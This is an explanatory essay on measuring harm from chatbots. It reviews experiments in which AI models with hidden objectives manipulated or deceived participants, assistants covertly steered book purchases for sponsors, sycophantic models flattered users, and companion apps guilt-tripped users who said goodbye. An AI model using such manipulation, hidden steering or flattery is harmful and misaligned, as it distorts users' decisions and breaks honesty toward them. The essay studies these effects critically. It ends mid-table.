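On June 9, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused Meta and YouTube's request to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The companies had relied partly on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. According to the Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026), Kuhl ruled that neither this law nor the First Amendment bars claims about addictive design features. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported Meta's appeal in July, and YouTube appealed a few days later. More than 2,200 plaintiffs are making similar claims in federal court, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *Navigating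 the first-instance Judgments in Social Media Addiction Litigation*.

The legal distinction between a platform's design and its users' posts resembles the one researchers draw when they change the ranking and leave the rest of the product alone. But the jury was not estimating a welfare loss, and an award of $6 million to one person does not measure what the average user has lost. A feature that gives most users a small benefit but seriously harms one child in ten thousand could have a positive average effect, and a company that knew of the danger and did nothing could still be negligent. A feature that costs each of 200 million people a dollar a year does $200 million of damage, but probably nobody will sue.

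Meta said in response to the verdict that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app." Researchers could test that claim for teenagers on average by changing the app for a randomly chosen group of them. But they could not find out how K.G.M. would have fared with a different Instagram, which was the kind of question the jury had to answer.

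## Testing whether a chatbot talks people into worse decisions

A feed influences people through what it shows them, but a chatbot can also argue with them, answer their objections and adapt its case to what they reveal about themselves. If a company gives a chatbot a goal, such as selling a particular product, an evaluator needs to find out whether the people who talk to it make worse decisions.

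### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes kinds of influence. Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

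Suppose someone asks a chatbot which of two phone plans to buy. A chatbot that compares the prices is using rational persuasion. If it suggests that only a bad parent would choose the cheaper plan, it is manipulating the user through guilt, and if it lies about a fee, it is deceiving them.

Akbulut and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done to a person by undermining their reasoning, whatever the result. Outcome harm occurs only if the person's beliefs or behavior change in a way that is bad for them. Either can occur without the other. The cruise-ship advertisements that got Norman to save for retirement told him nothing useful but left him better off, while someone who takes a job for sound reasons may end up worse off because the employer goes bankrupt a month later. A company may have good reason to forbid manipulation even when it turns out well, but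 showing how users fare requires evidence about outcomes.

### A changed mind may be a better one

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took the quiz alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The human persuaders also earned money for succeeding.

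| Persuader | Correct when it argued for the right answer | Correct when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2 percent right. With Claude trying to persuade them, they got 82.4 percent right when it argued for correct answers and 55.1 percent when it argued for wrong ones. The same model therefore raised or lowered people's earnings depending on which answers it argued for. Averaging the two scores hides nearly all of this effect, because the result, about 68.8 percent, is barely below the score of people working alone. Quiz takers went along with Claude 68 percent of the time overall, but that figure doesn't show whether it helped them.

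Claude's influence also weakened as the quiz went on, mainly when it argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers who stayed confident in a right answer despite Claude's arguments were less likely to go along with Claude afterward. So a test with a single conversation may overstate how much a chatbot would mislead regular users, at least on subjects where they can tell it is wrong.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

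Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on questions without an answer key. They recruited 10,101 people for nine experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. They said how far they supported a policy, how they would divide a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one, or which of two invented food supplements they preferred. Chance then placed each person in one of three conditions:

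- **Explicit steering:** The model had a hidden goal of moving the participant toward one side, and instructions to use manipulative cues such as appeals to fear.
- **Non-explicit steering:** The model had the same kind of hidden goal, but its instructions did not mention manipulative cues and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.
- **Control:** The participant read a set of cards that favored one side and did not talk to a chatbot.

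After at least five exchanges with the chatbot, or after reading the cards, participants gave their view again. The researchers counted a "flip" when someone who had started on the side opposite the assigned one crossed the midpoint. They counted a belief as strengthened when someone who had started on the assigned side, or at the midpoint, moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

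Participants could then act on their views with real stakes, or so they thought. They could donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, invest an extra dollar in their chosen strategy, or give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious. These percentages come from the study's published counts:

| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
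|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: invested the extra money | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

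The chatbot had its largest effects in finance. In policy, it changed more minds than the cards did and got more people to sign a petition (about 40 percent versus 34 percent), but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, the version without explicit instructions to manipulate strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did.

The health result partly reflects the cards the chatbot was compared with. The health cards looked like reviews from other users and influenced people more than the finance and policy cards did. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable. Results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Results for one subject in one country are therefore weak evidence about a different subject in another country.

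### Why manipulative cues did not predict success

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to search the policy chats for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, attacks on an outside group, false promises and false urgency. With explicit steering, 30.3 percent of the chatbot's responses contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8 percent without it. But 49 percent of people flipped with steering and 46 percent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

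One reason is that a total count combines cues that went with different results. People changed their minds less often in chats with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in chats where the model maligned a group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These correlations don't show which cues change minds, though. A chatbot may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

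The count is also imprecise, because the model that searched for cues was 95 percent accurate on clear examples but only 57 percent accurate on a set of harder ones. Both versions of the chatbot also argued for one side, which may account for much of their influence. A chatbot can leave out every good point about the alternative without using any of the eight cues.

Instructing the chatbot to manipulate people sometimes made a difference. On health topics, explicit steering changed the minds of 55 percent of people, compared with 41 percent without it, although the researchers did not count cues in those chats. A high cue count is evidence of process harm, but a chatbot with a low count may still change people's decisions.

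### What a shift toward an assigned side shows

Akbulut and colleagues use changes in belief and behavior as a proxy for harmful outcomes, partly because it would be unethical to deliberately do participants serious harm. But the model succeeded whether it talked someone into the risky fund or the stable one, and choosing the stable one might be excellent advice for a person about to retire.

In finance, explicit steering flipped 65 of every 100 people who started on the opposite side, and the cards flipped 35, so the chatbot accounts for 30 extra flips. Assume that people were equally easy to flip whether or not their first choice was right for them. The effect on their welfare then depends on how many had been right to begin with:

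| Share whose first choice was right for them | Extra people made worse off | Extra people made better off |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21 | 9 |
| 50% | 15 | 15 |
| 30% | 9 | 21 |

The flip rate is the same in every row, but the quiz suggests that people are easier to move toward the truth than away from it. If so, actual outcomes would be somewhat better than these rows show.

The money measures have a similar problem. British and American participants heard that their extra dollar or pound could double, stay the same or lose half its value. If those results were equally likely, an invested dollar would be worth (2 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or about $1.17, on average, so the people who invested because of the chatbot may have made the better decision.

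The study shows that the model can change what people believe and, in finance, what they do with money. That makes harmful outcomes possible, which should worry anyone who thinks a company might give such a model a bad goal. But a change in beliefs or behavior isn't itself a measure of harm.

### Chatbots with hidden objectives

Researchers can get closer to measuring harm by making some options worse from the start. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants three scenarios each, about either purchases or emotional problems. Each scenario had a scripted request and four options, one written to suit the request and three to be harmful. A shopper looking for a fitness tracker, for example, could end up with a product that probably didn't exist, one that cost more than the budget, or one whose subscription fees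 would exceed the budget over time.

Participants rated the options, talked to one of three chatbots for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o. One tried to help the user, one had a hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option, and one had the same kind of goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

In the purchase scenarios, about 60 percent of ratings shifted to a harmful option with either manipulative chatbot. The paper gives the rate for the helpful chatbot as 28 percent in its results section and 36 percent in its abstract. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were about 42 percent with the manipulative chatbots and 13 percent with the helpful one. The list of tactics made little difference, which fits DeepMind's finding that more manipulative cues don't reliably produce more success. Most people also found the manipulative chatbots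 helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

A tracker that exceeds the budget fails the shopper's request, so choosing it is better evidence of a worse decision than a shift toward a random side. But the shopper was imaginary, and nobody spent any money. In the emotional scenarios, the researchers used psychological research on coping to decide which option was best. Someone who prefers to vent to a friend before making a plan may know better than the researchers what works for them.

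Participants' ratings from before the chat provide a standard for judging their later choices. A switch to a lower-ranked option is not necessarily harmful, because people ask for advice when they are open to changing their ranking. Some participants switched to a harmful option even after talking to the helpful chatbot. The earlier ranking is a useful starting point, but an evaluator also needs to know why it changed.

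### Looking for mistakes

Under Bernheim's test, a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood the options and would have chosen differently otherwise. In DeepMind's experiments, the researchers did not check what participants believed about the risks and returns, or let them choose again after correcting an error, so the results don't show that people chose badly.

The quiz comes closest to passing. Anyone who picks a wrong answer hoping to be paid is mistaken about which answer pays, and the error rate among people who worked alone shows how often that would have happened without Claude. This supports a finding that Claude harmed participants on average, although the harm is only the loss of a small reward. Few decisions outside a quiz have an answer key, and the participants couldn't look anything up.

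The hidden-objective design could pass with two additions. Suppose a real shopper talks to a chatbot and picks an $80 tracker with a $10 monthly fee over a $150 tracker with no fee. The researcher asks what the choice will cost over two years, and the shopper says $100. The true cost is $80 + (24 × $10) = $320. As in the phone-insurance example, the researcher corrects the error and lets the shopper choose again. If the shopper switches to the $150 tracker, the original choice was a mistake. If they keep the $80 one, they may prefer it, or the chatbot may have misled them about something else, such as the other tracker's accuracy. The researcher should therefore also check their beliefs about the rejected product.

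### Warning people during the conversation

Warning users is another way to correct a false belief, in this case about whose interests the chatbot serves. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, such as nudging them toward risky financial decisions. After the third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic. These users could click to see the manipulative phrase, how it might be affecting them and what hidden aim it might serve.

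People's beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale without warnings, and 3.3 points with them. This suggests that much of the chatbot's influence depended on people not recognizing what it was doing, but the researchers measured agreement with a statement, not any decisions that followed.

They also did not test the warnings on an honest chatbot. Someone who hears that a chatbot is manipulative may discount everything it says, including good advice. Giving the same warnings to people using an honest chatbot would show how much harm a false alarm does.

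The warnings would be hard to use in practice because they relied on the chatbot's own plan, which named a tactic before each reply, and a seller is unlikely to share that plan. Smith and colleagues tried to detect tactics from the text alone, but a language model's labels hardly agreed with those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other.

### Assistants that work for a seller

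Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested assistants that served sponsors as well as users. They asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. They secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book |
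|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% |

The small drop with labels could be due to chance. Warnings worked much better in the experiment by Smith and colleagues, perhaps because they pointed out the sentences that steered users, while a "Sponsored" label only identifies the product. This explanation is a guess because the studies measured different things.

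The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but their treatment of the other books was a better predictor of their success. They added caveats about those books or described them in a few flat sentences. Neither tactic is among the eight cues that DeepMind counted.

To see whether people valued the books they had picked, Salvi and colleagues let them keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no significant differences among the five groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real conviction. It may also mean that the sponsored books were about as good for these readers as the others, since they were selected at random from books that matched the reader's request. But a single price is a crude measure, because someone steered from a book they valued at $6 to one they valued at $2 would keep either book rather than take $1, and the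 test would miss the $4 loss.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. This resembles the test for mistakes, because most people had not noticed any steering and some chose differently once they knew. But the share fell just as much among people who had seen the warning and labels all along, so some may have been reacting to learning that the study was about manipulation.

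The corrected choice was also incomplete, because learning that a book is sponsored doesn't undo a dull description of the other books, and participants could swap their book only for a dollar, not for another book. The experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect a large share of purchases without most people noticing, but not how much worse off the buyers were.

### Comparing the result with an undivided agent

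In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) describe the problem using the economic theory of delegation, in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal. A shopping assistant may serve "shadow principals," such as advertisers or the company that built it, as well as the user who appears to be its principal. Stocker and Lehr call for ways to measure what such agents obtain when they bargain.

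An evaluator could compare the assistant's result with what an undivided agent, one that serves only the user, would have obtained:

loss from divided loyalty = net value of the undivided agent's result − net value of the actual result

Net value is what the product is worth to the user minus its price. In an invented example, someone needs a vacuum cleaner:

| Who chooses | Worth to the user | Price | Net value |
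|---|---|---|---|
| User without an assistant | $160 | $150 | $10 |
| Seller's assistant | $200 | $180 | $20 |
| Undivided assistant | $190 | $150 | $40 |

The seller's assistant does no total harm, because the user gains $10 more than they would by shopping alone. But the user gains $20 less than they would with the undivided assistant. If the undivided assistant cost the user $5 per purchase because no seller was paying for it, this shortfall would be $15.

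Both assistants should use the same model and catalog, and differ only in whether they are instructed to favor the seller. Otherwise the evaluator could mistake a lack of skill for disloyalty. The evaluator should also ask the user to value each product from a plain description that doesn't reveal which assistant chose it, since a persuasive assistant can inflate the user's valuation of its own pick.

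The helpful chatbot in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues is a kind of undivided agent, because it used the same model and saw the same options as the manipulative ones. That experiment lacks only real purchases. The book experiment had real stakes but no undivided assistant, because every version promoted the sponsored books in some way. Since sponsorship was random, about 20 percent of people would have chosen a sponsored book with an undivided assistant. The most persuasive version therefore changed the choice of at least 41 people in 100, though how much this harmed each of them is unknown.

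The cost could be higher in a real store, because sellers don't sponsor products at random and may pay most to promote those with the largest profit margins. However, a company with a good but unknown product also has a reason to pay for attention.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its results. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary of Article 5, the Act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. If we read this as a standard of proof, counting manipulative cues is not enough, because the count is evidence only of the technique. Showing that a chatbot changed people's decisions is also not enough, unless the new decisions were significantly worse for them.

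Small losses spread over many buyers are the difficult case, because a court would have to decide whether they count as significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society, which is one reason they measure effects below the legal threshold.

Researchers can't ethically demonstrate significant harm directly, because they would have to cause it, for example by persuading participants to give up their life savings. A regulator could instead run a small-stakes experiment to get evidence that a chatbot causes people to misjudge something like the fees on a pension. It could then use company records to find out how many customers moved their pensions after talking to that chatbot, and whether the fees cost them enough for the law to apply.

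## Testing chatbots trained for approval or return visits

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments had instructions to promote a product or a belief. A chatbot without such instructions can still work against its users if a company trains it toward a goal that only partly matches their interests, such as getting them to rate its answers highly or come back the next day.

### How approval becomes a target

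Training on approval usually starts with comparisons. People see two replies to the same message and pick the better one, and the company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their picks. The reward model gives each reply a score, r, and a standard formula turns two scores into a probability:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73 percent of the time. The company then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher. People may prefer a reply because it is correct or because it flatters them, and the score goes up either way.

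Companies usually combine several signals, and the weights can determine which reply scores higher. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 for quality and 5 for predicted thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality has a weight of 1 and thumbs-up ratings have a weight of 0.2, the honest reply scores higher, 9 to 7.8. If the weight on thumbs-up ratings rises to 0.6, the flattering reply scores higher, 11.4 to 11.

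OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. It wrote that the new signal from users' ratings weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025, *Invisible Saboteurs*). The A/B test before the launch did not reveal the problem, because a test that relies on users' approval can't detect a fault that users approve of.

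### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta tuned the chatbots that play user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement. Between January 2024 and September 2025, the company worked through 15 versions, repeating roughly the same cycle:

1. Collect conversations with the current version.
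2. Have trained annotators rank alternative replies by how engaging they are, and fit reward models to the rankings.
3. Train other models to predict what users will do, such as give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.
4. Generate new replies to users' messages, keep those with high scores, and train the next version on them. Further training then raises the scores that the reward models give.
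5. Test the new version on randomly chosen users for seven days.

Meta tested eight versions this way after the public launch in July 2024, and seven of them increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth (how widely people use the chatbots) and 19.4 percent in depth (how much they use them).

Some of this increase probably came from changes that users would welcome. The characters' score for following instructions rose from 59.2 to 84.8 percent, and annotators also marked needless refusals and repetitive phrases. A user who creates a gruff sea captain has good reason to keep talking if the character acts like one. But a character can also keep people talking by making them feel guilty about leaving, and a model that predicts continued conversation would reward that too.

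Meta judged its chatbot versions on engagement, safety and how well characters followed their descriptions. None of these criteria measures whether users were better off, so the results can't show whether the chatbots acted against users' interests. Meta had already randomly assigned users to versions, which is the hardest part of testing this, and could have asked both groups a month later how they were sleeping and whether they were glad of the time they had spent chatting.

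### A mental-health app tuned on next-day returns

A company can also tune a chatbot without retraining it by rewriting its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, did this for Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In each of eight cycles, AI agents studied recent conversations and proposed new prompts. The company tested one to three of them on users for about 48 hours. It excluded any prompt that did worse on tests of safety or sycophancy, then adopted the one that most increased the share of users who returned the next day. If none did better, it kept the current prompt.

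Multiplying the measured gains gives a total increase of 29.4 percent in next-day returns, but Zhu and colleagues reduce this to 13.2 percent to correct for the winner's curse. Suppose three new prompts are exactly as good as the current one, and chance moves each measured result up or down with a standard deviation of 4 percent. The highest-scoring of the three will look about 3.4 percent better on average. A company that adopts the apparent winner of eight such tests will calculate a total gain of about 31 percent (1.034⁸ ≈ 1.31), although the prompts are no better than the one it started with.

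To correct for this, Zhu and colleagues pulled each winner's gain toward the average for all the prompts they had tested. Only two of the eight cycles produced a convincing gain on their own, but the corrected total was clearly above zero from the fifth cycle onward. So the tuning very probably did bring more people back, though the correction doesn't show whether coming back was good for them.

Zhu and colleagues defend next-day returns as an adequate stand-in for recovery. The app records returns automatically, while many people don't finish clinical questionnaires. Among Ash's users, those who engage more also tend to improve more on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. The app also can't help people who leave after one conversation.

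These are reasonable grounds for caring about returns, but people who are getting better may find it easier to keep up with an app, so recovery could be causing the engagement. Even if the original chatbot did relieve depression, a prompt tuned for return visits might bring people back in some other way, such as by leaving a worry unresolved overnight. The company's sycophancy tests would catch some of these cases. A sample of PHQ-9 scores from users randomly assigned to the old and new prompts would be better evidence, even if many people failed to answer.

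### Predicting engagement before anyone sees the chatbot

Live tests are slow, so Meta also built a tool that estimates how a new version will affect engagement before any user tries it. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, trained a model to predict whether a user would start another session within six hours. They ran it on new versions' replies to a fixed set of conversations, then combined its scores with other information, such as whether the new version belonged to a more capable or less capable class of model.

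The researchers checked the tool against 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. It predicted a clear effect in 75 of them and was right in 58. The other 17 had no clear effect, and the tool never predicted an increase where there was a clear decrease, or the reverse. A company with such a tool can search many more versions for an engaging one, which makes it more important to know how engagement affects users.

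Li and colleagues write that the tool's target "is not user welfare". They explain that tuning a chatbot toward this target could reward needlessly long interactions, and that the six-hour measure doesn't distinguish users who return because the answer was useful from those who return because it wasn't. They recommend using the tool only to decide which versions to test, and leaving launch decisions to live experiments and human review. This limit is sensible, but the live experiments also measure engagement, so any check on welfare has to come from the reviewers.

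Without the other information, when the two versions differed in capability, 31 of the model's 32 confident predictions were in the wrong direction. Both the prediction and the outcome were kinds of engagement, but the relation between them still did not hold when the chatbot changed. The relation between engagement and depression could also fail to hold for Ash.

### Advice that takes the user's side

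Training chatbots for approval would do little harm if people preferred the chatbots that served them best. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did. On posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

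The researchers then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it in an eight-round chat. A random half talked to a chatbot that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and the rest talked to one that did not. On seven-point scales, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt about 1.0 point more in the right and were about 0.5 points less willing to apologize or make amends. The effects were larger in two further experiments with written scenarios. They did not depend on whether the reply sounded warm or whether people believed a human had written it.

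In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants still rated the sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Training a chatbot on these ratings would make it more sycophantic, and the sycophantic version made people less willing to apologize.

It is less certain whether that version is worse for the user. The researchers measured intentions and did not check who later apologized. Some people in real conflicts are in the right, and the scale can't distinguish stubbornness from justified confidence. Some of the damage may also fall on the other person in the conflict, which matters morally but is not a loss to the user. In the written scenarios, the comparison reply told people they were wrong, so the difference combines the effects of flattery and criticism.

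Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, avoided this last problem by including a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those assigned a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks.

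| Outcome after three weeks | Sycophantic compared with neutral chatbot (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | −0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 (not significant) |

The drop in satisfaction would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Satisfaction was one of the study's exploratory measures, so the finding needs to be replicated. People who used the sycophantic chatbot also came closer to preferring it over friends and family as a source of advice. The researchers found no difference in emotional well-being among the three chatbots, but with about 340 people per group, they could easily have missed an effect as small as the 0.06 that Allcott and colleagues found for leaving Facebook.

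The neutral chatbot ran on the same model, GPT-4o, so it was clearly feasible, and the lower satisfaction is evidence of a shortfall. Evidence of total harm would require a comparison with the people who had no chatbot.

In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three styles, unlabeled, for three exchanges each and then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

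This choice is not yet a mistake by Bernheim's test. Nobody can learn from nine short exchanges that their friends may seem less satisfying in three weeks. An evaluator would have to tell people about that result and let them choose again. Some might stay with the sycophantic chatbot, since satisfaction with friends fell by an average of only 0.19 points on a seven-point scale and they may care more about feeling understood.

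### Harm that users don't notice

Programming advice is easier to evaluate than personal advice because code can be tested. Bo and colleagues had 24 students who were new to machine learning fix two faulty programs. Each student used one chatbot that went along with their misconceptions and another that corrected them. With the agreeable chatbot, students kept more of their false beliefs and ended with worse programs. They relied on unhelpful advice in 47 percent of interactions with it, compared with 3 percent with the other chatbot.

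Yet the students rated the two chatbots equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71 percent said they noticed no difference. The sample was small, at 24 people, and the agreeable chatbot was an extreme case because the researchers designed it to validate misconceptions. But the result is stronger evidence of a shortfall than a change in someone's willingness to apologize, because the students themselves wanted working programs.

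Experienced users may notice more flattery. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. In these, people described testing ChatGPT by giving it deliberately bad business ideas or by asking a rival model the same question. But people who post about flattery have noticed it, so these discussions can't show how many others miss it.

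Anthropic's data suggest that users' ratings depend heavily on what they notice. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that the chatbot could be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. They call this disempowerment potential. The most common severe form, in which the chatbot confirmed delusions or made up information, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of some kind was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent.

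Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. Only conversations with signs that users had acted or judged against their own values were rated below average. These signs often included regret, as when people sent a message Claude had drafted and later told it "it wasn't me".

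The pattern makes sense, because someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy doesn't know anything has gone wrong, while someone who has sent a disastrous message to an ex-partner finds out quickly. A company can use approval data to detect the disastrous message, but the conspiracy theory will look like a success in the same data.

These ratings don't prove that users prefer worse advice, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker reply, and people who press a rating button may differ from those who don't. Training also won't necessarily favor the replies that users rated highly. Sharma and colleagues took one of Anthropic's own reward models, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, and had it pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts. Its picks were disempowering about as often as replies chosen at random, so using it neither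 noticeably reduced nor increased disempowerment on these prompts. Training Claude on the raw ratings might have increased it.

### What users get from these chatbots

A fair test also has to count the benefits. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, some of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. Participants valued having someone to talk to at any hour, without judgment and without burdening their friends. One couldn't afford therapy at $200 or even at a discounted rate. Others had moved away from their friends or lost their insurance. Many also worried about depending on the chatbot or hearing only their own side of a story, and some kept using it anyway.

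In the Reddit discussions, Noshin and colleagues found people dealing with trauma or isolation who sought out affirming replies for comfort. For them, the flattery itself may be part of the benefit.

Eighteen interviews can't show how common any of this is, but they do affect which comparison is fair. A chatbot may look poor next to a good therapist, but even a flattering one could be an improvement for someone who would otherwise lie awake alone, which would rule out total harm for that person. There would still be a shortfall if the company could offer the same companionship at 3 a.m. with better advice.

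### A month or more of use

Trials of longer use have mostly found no large benefits or harms. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week experiment with 981 people, who agreed to use ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence.

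In the trial's best-known result, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, and loneliness may have led them to use it more. Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so it can't show the total harm of having one. The deactivation experiment, in which ChatGPT users became less lonely without AI, is better suited to measuring that.

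Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. They ran month-long randomized trials as part of a project with 3,532 participants. They measured liking, which is how much people enjoy the conversations, separately from wanting, which includes attachment and the intention to come back.

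At first, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions more, but this advantage shrank over the month while signs of attachment grew. An engagement measure would detect the growing attachment but not the fading enjoyment. Both enjoyment and attachment were greatest when relationship-seeking was moderate, so a company that kept strengthening this trait would eventually make its chatbot less appealing.

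Sharma and colleagues note that neither this project nor another randomized trial, by Luettgau and colleagues, found any discernible long-term benefit to users' well-being. A lack of benefit isn't necessarily harm, and people can reasonably want something that doesn't improve their scores on a loneliness scale. But when users grow more attached to a chatbot without enjoying it more, that is a warning sign that the chatbot may be steering them in a harmful direction, because enjoyment is the usual justification for a habit.

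### Chatbots that resist goodbyes

A chatbot's attempts to prolong a conversation are sometimes obvious. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. In more than a third of cases, the chatbots used tactics such as making the user feel guilty, hinting that the user was about to miss something, or ignoring the farewell.

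In experiments with American adults, these tactics increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Some of the tactics also made people more inclined to leave the app for good.

This is good evidence of a shortfall within that conversation. The user had already decided to leave, an app that says goodbye is easy to build, and people did not enjoy the extra minutes. But the loss per goodbye is probably tiny, and someone might stay for one more message out of curiosity and be glad they did. To measure the total loss, a company could randomly switch off the tactics for some users and compare how the two groups were doing months later.

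### The missing trial

No published experiment has directly tested whether tuning a chatbot harder for engagement makes its users worse off. Meta and Slingshot AI varied the tuning but chose versions by engagement, while researchers who measured well-being mostly varied a single trait, such as flattery. A better trial would use one chatbot at several strengths of tuning. It could generate several replies to each message and send the one with the highest score:

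score = quality + λ × predicted chance that the user returns tomorrow

The researchers would randomly assign each user a value of λ, from zero to the strongest tuning companies already use, and keep it fixed for three months. They would pay another group to go without a chatbot. An independent board would need the power to stop the trial if vulnerable users got worse.

Everyone would report their well-being, sleep and time with friends during the trial and again three months later, including those who had stopped using the chatbot. On a separate page, users could set optional limits for the following week. The researchers would also use random cash offers to find out how much each user valued their version, after checking what the user believed about it. Suppose the results looked like this:

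| Version | Messages per day | Value to the user per month | Loneliness compared with no chatbot (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning (λ = 0) | 12 | $8 | −0.05 |
| Light tuning | 15 | $9 | −0.06 |
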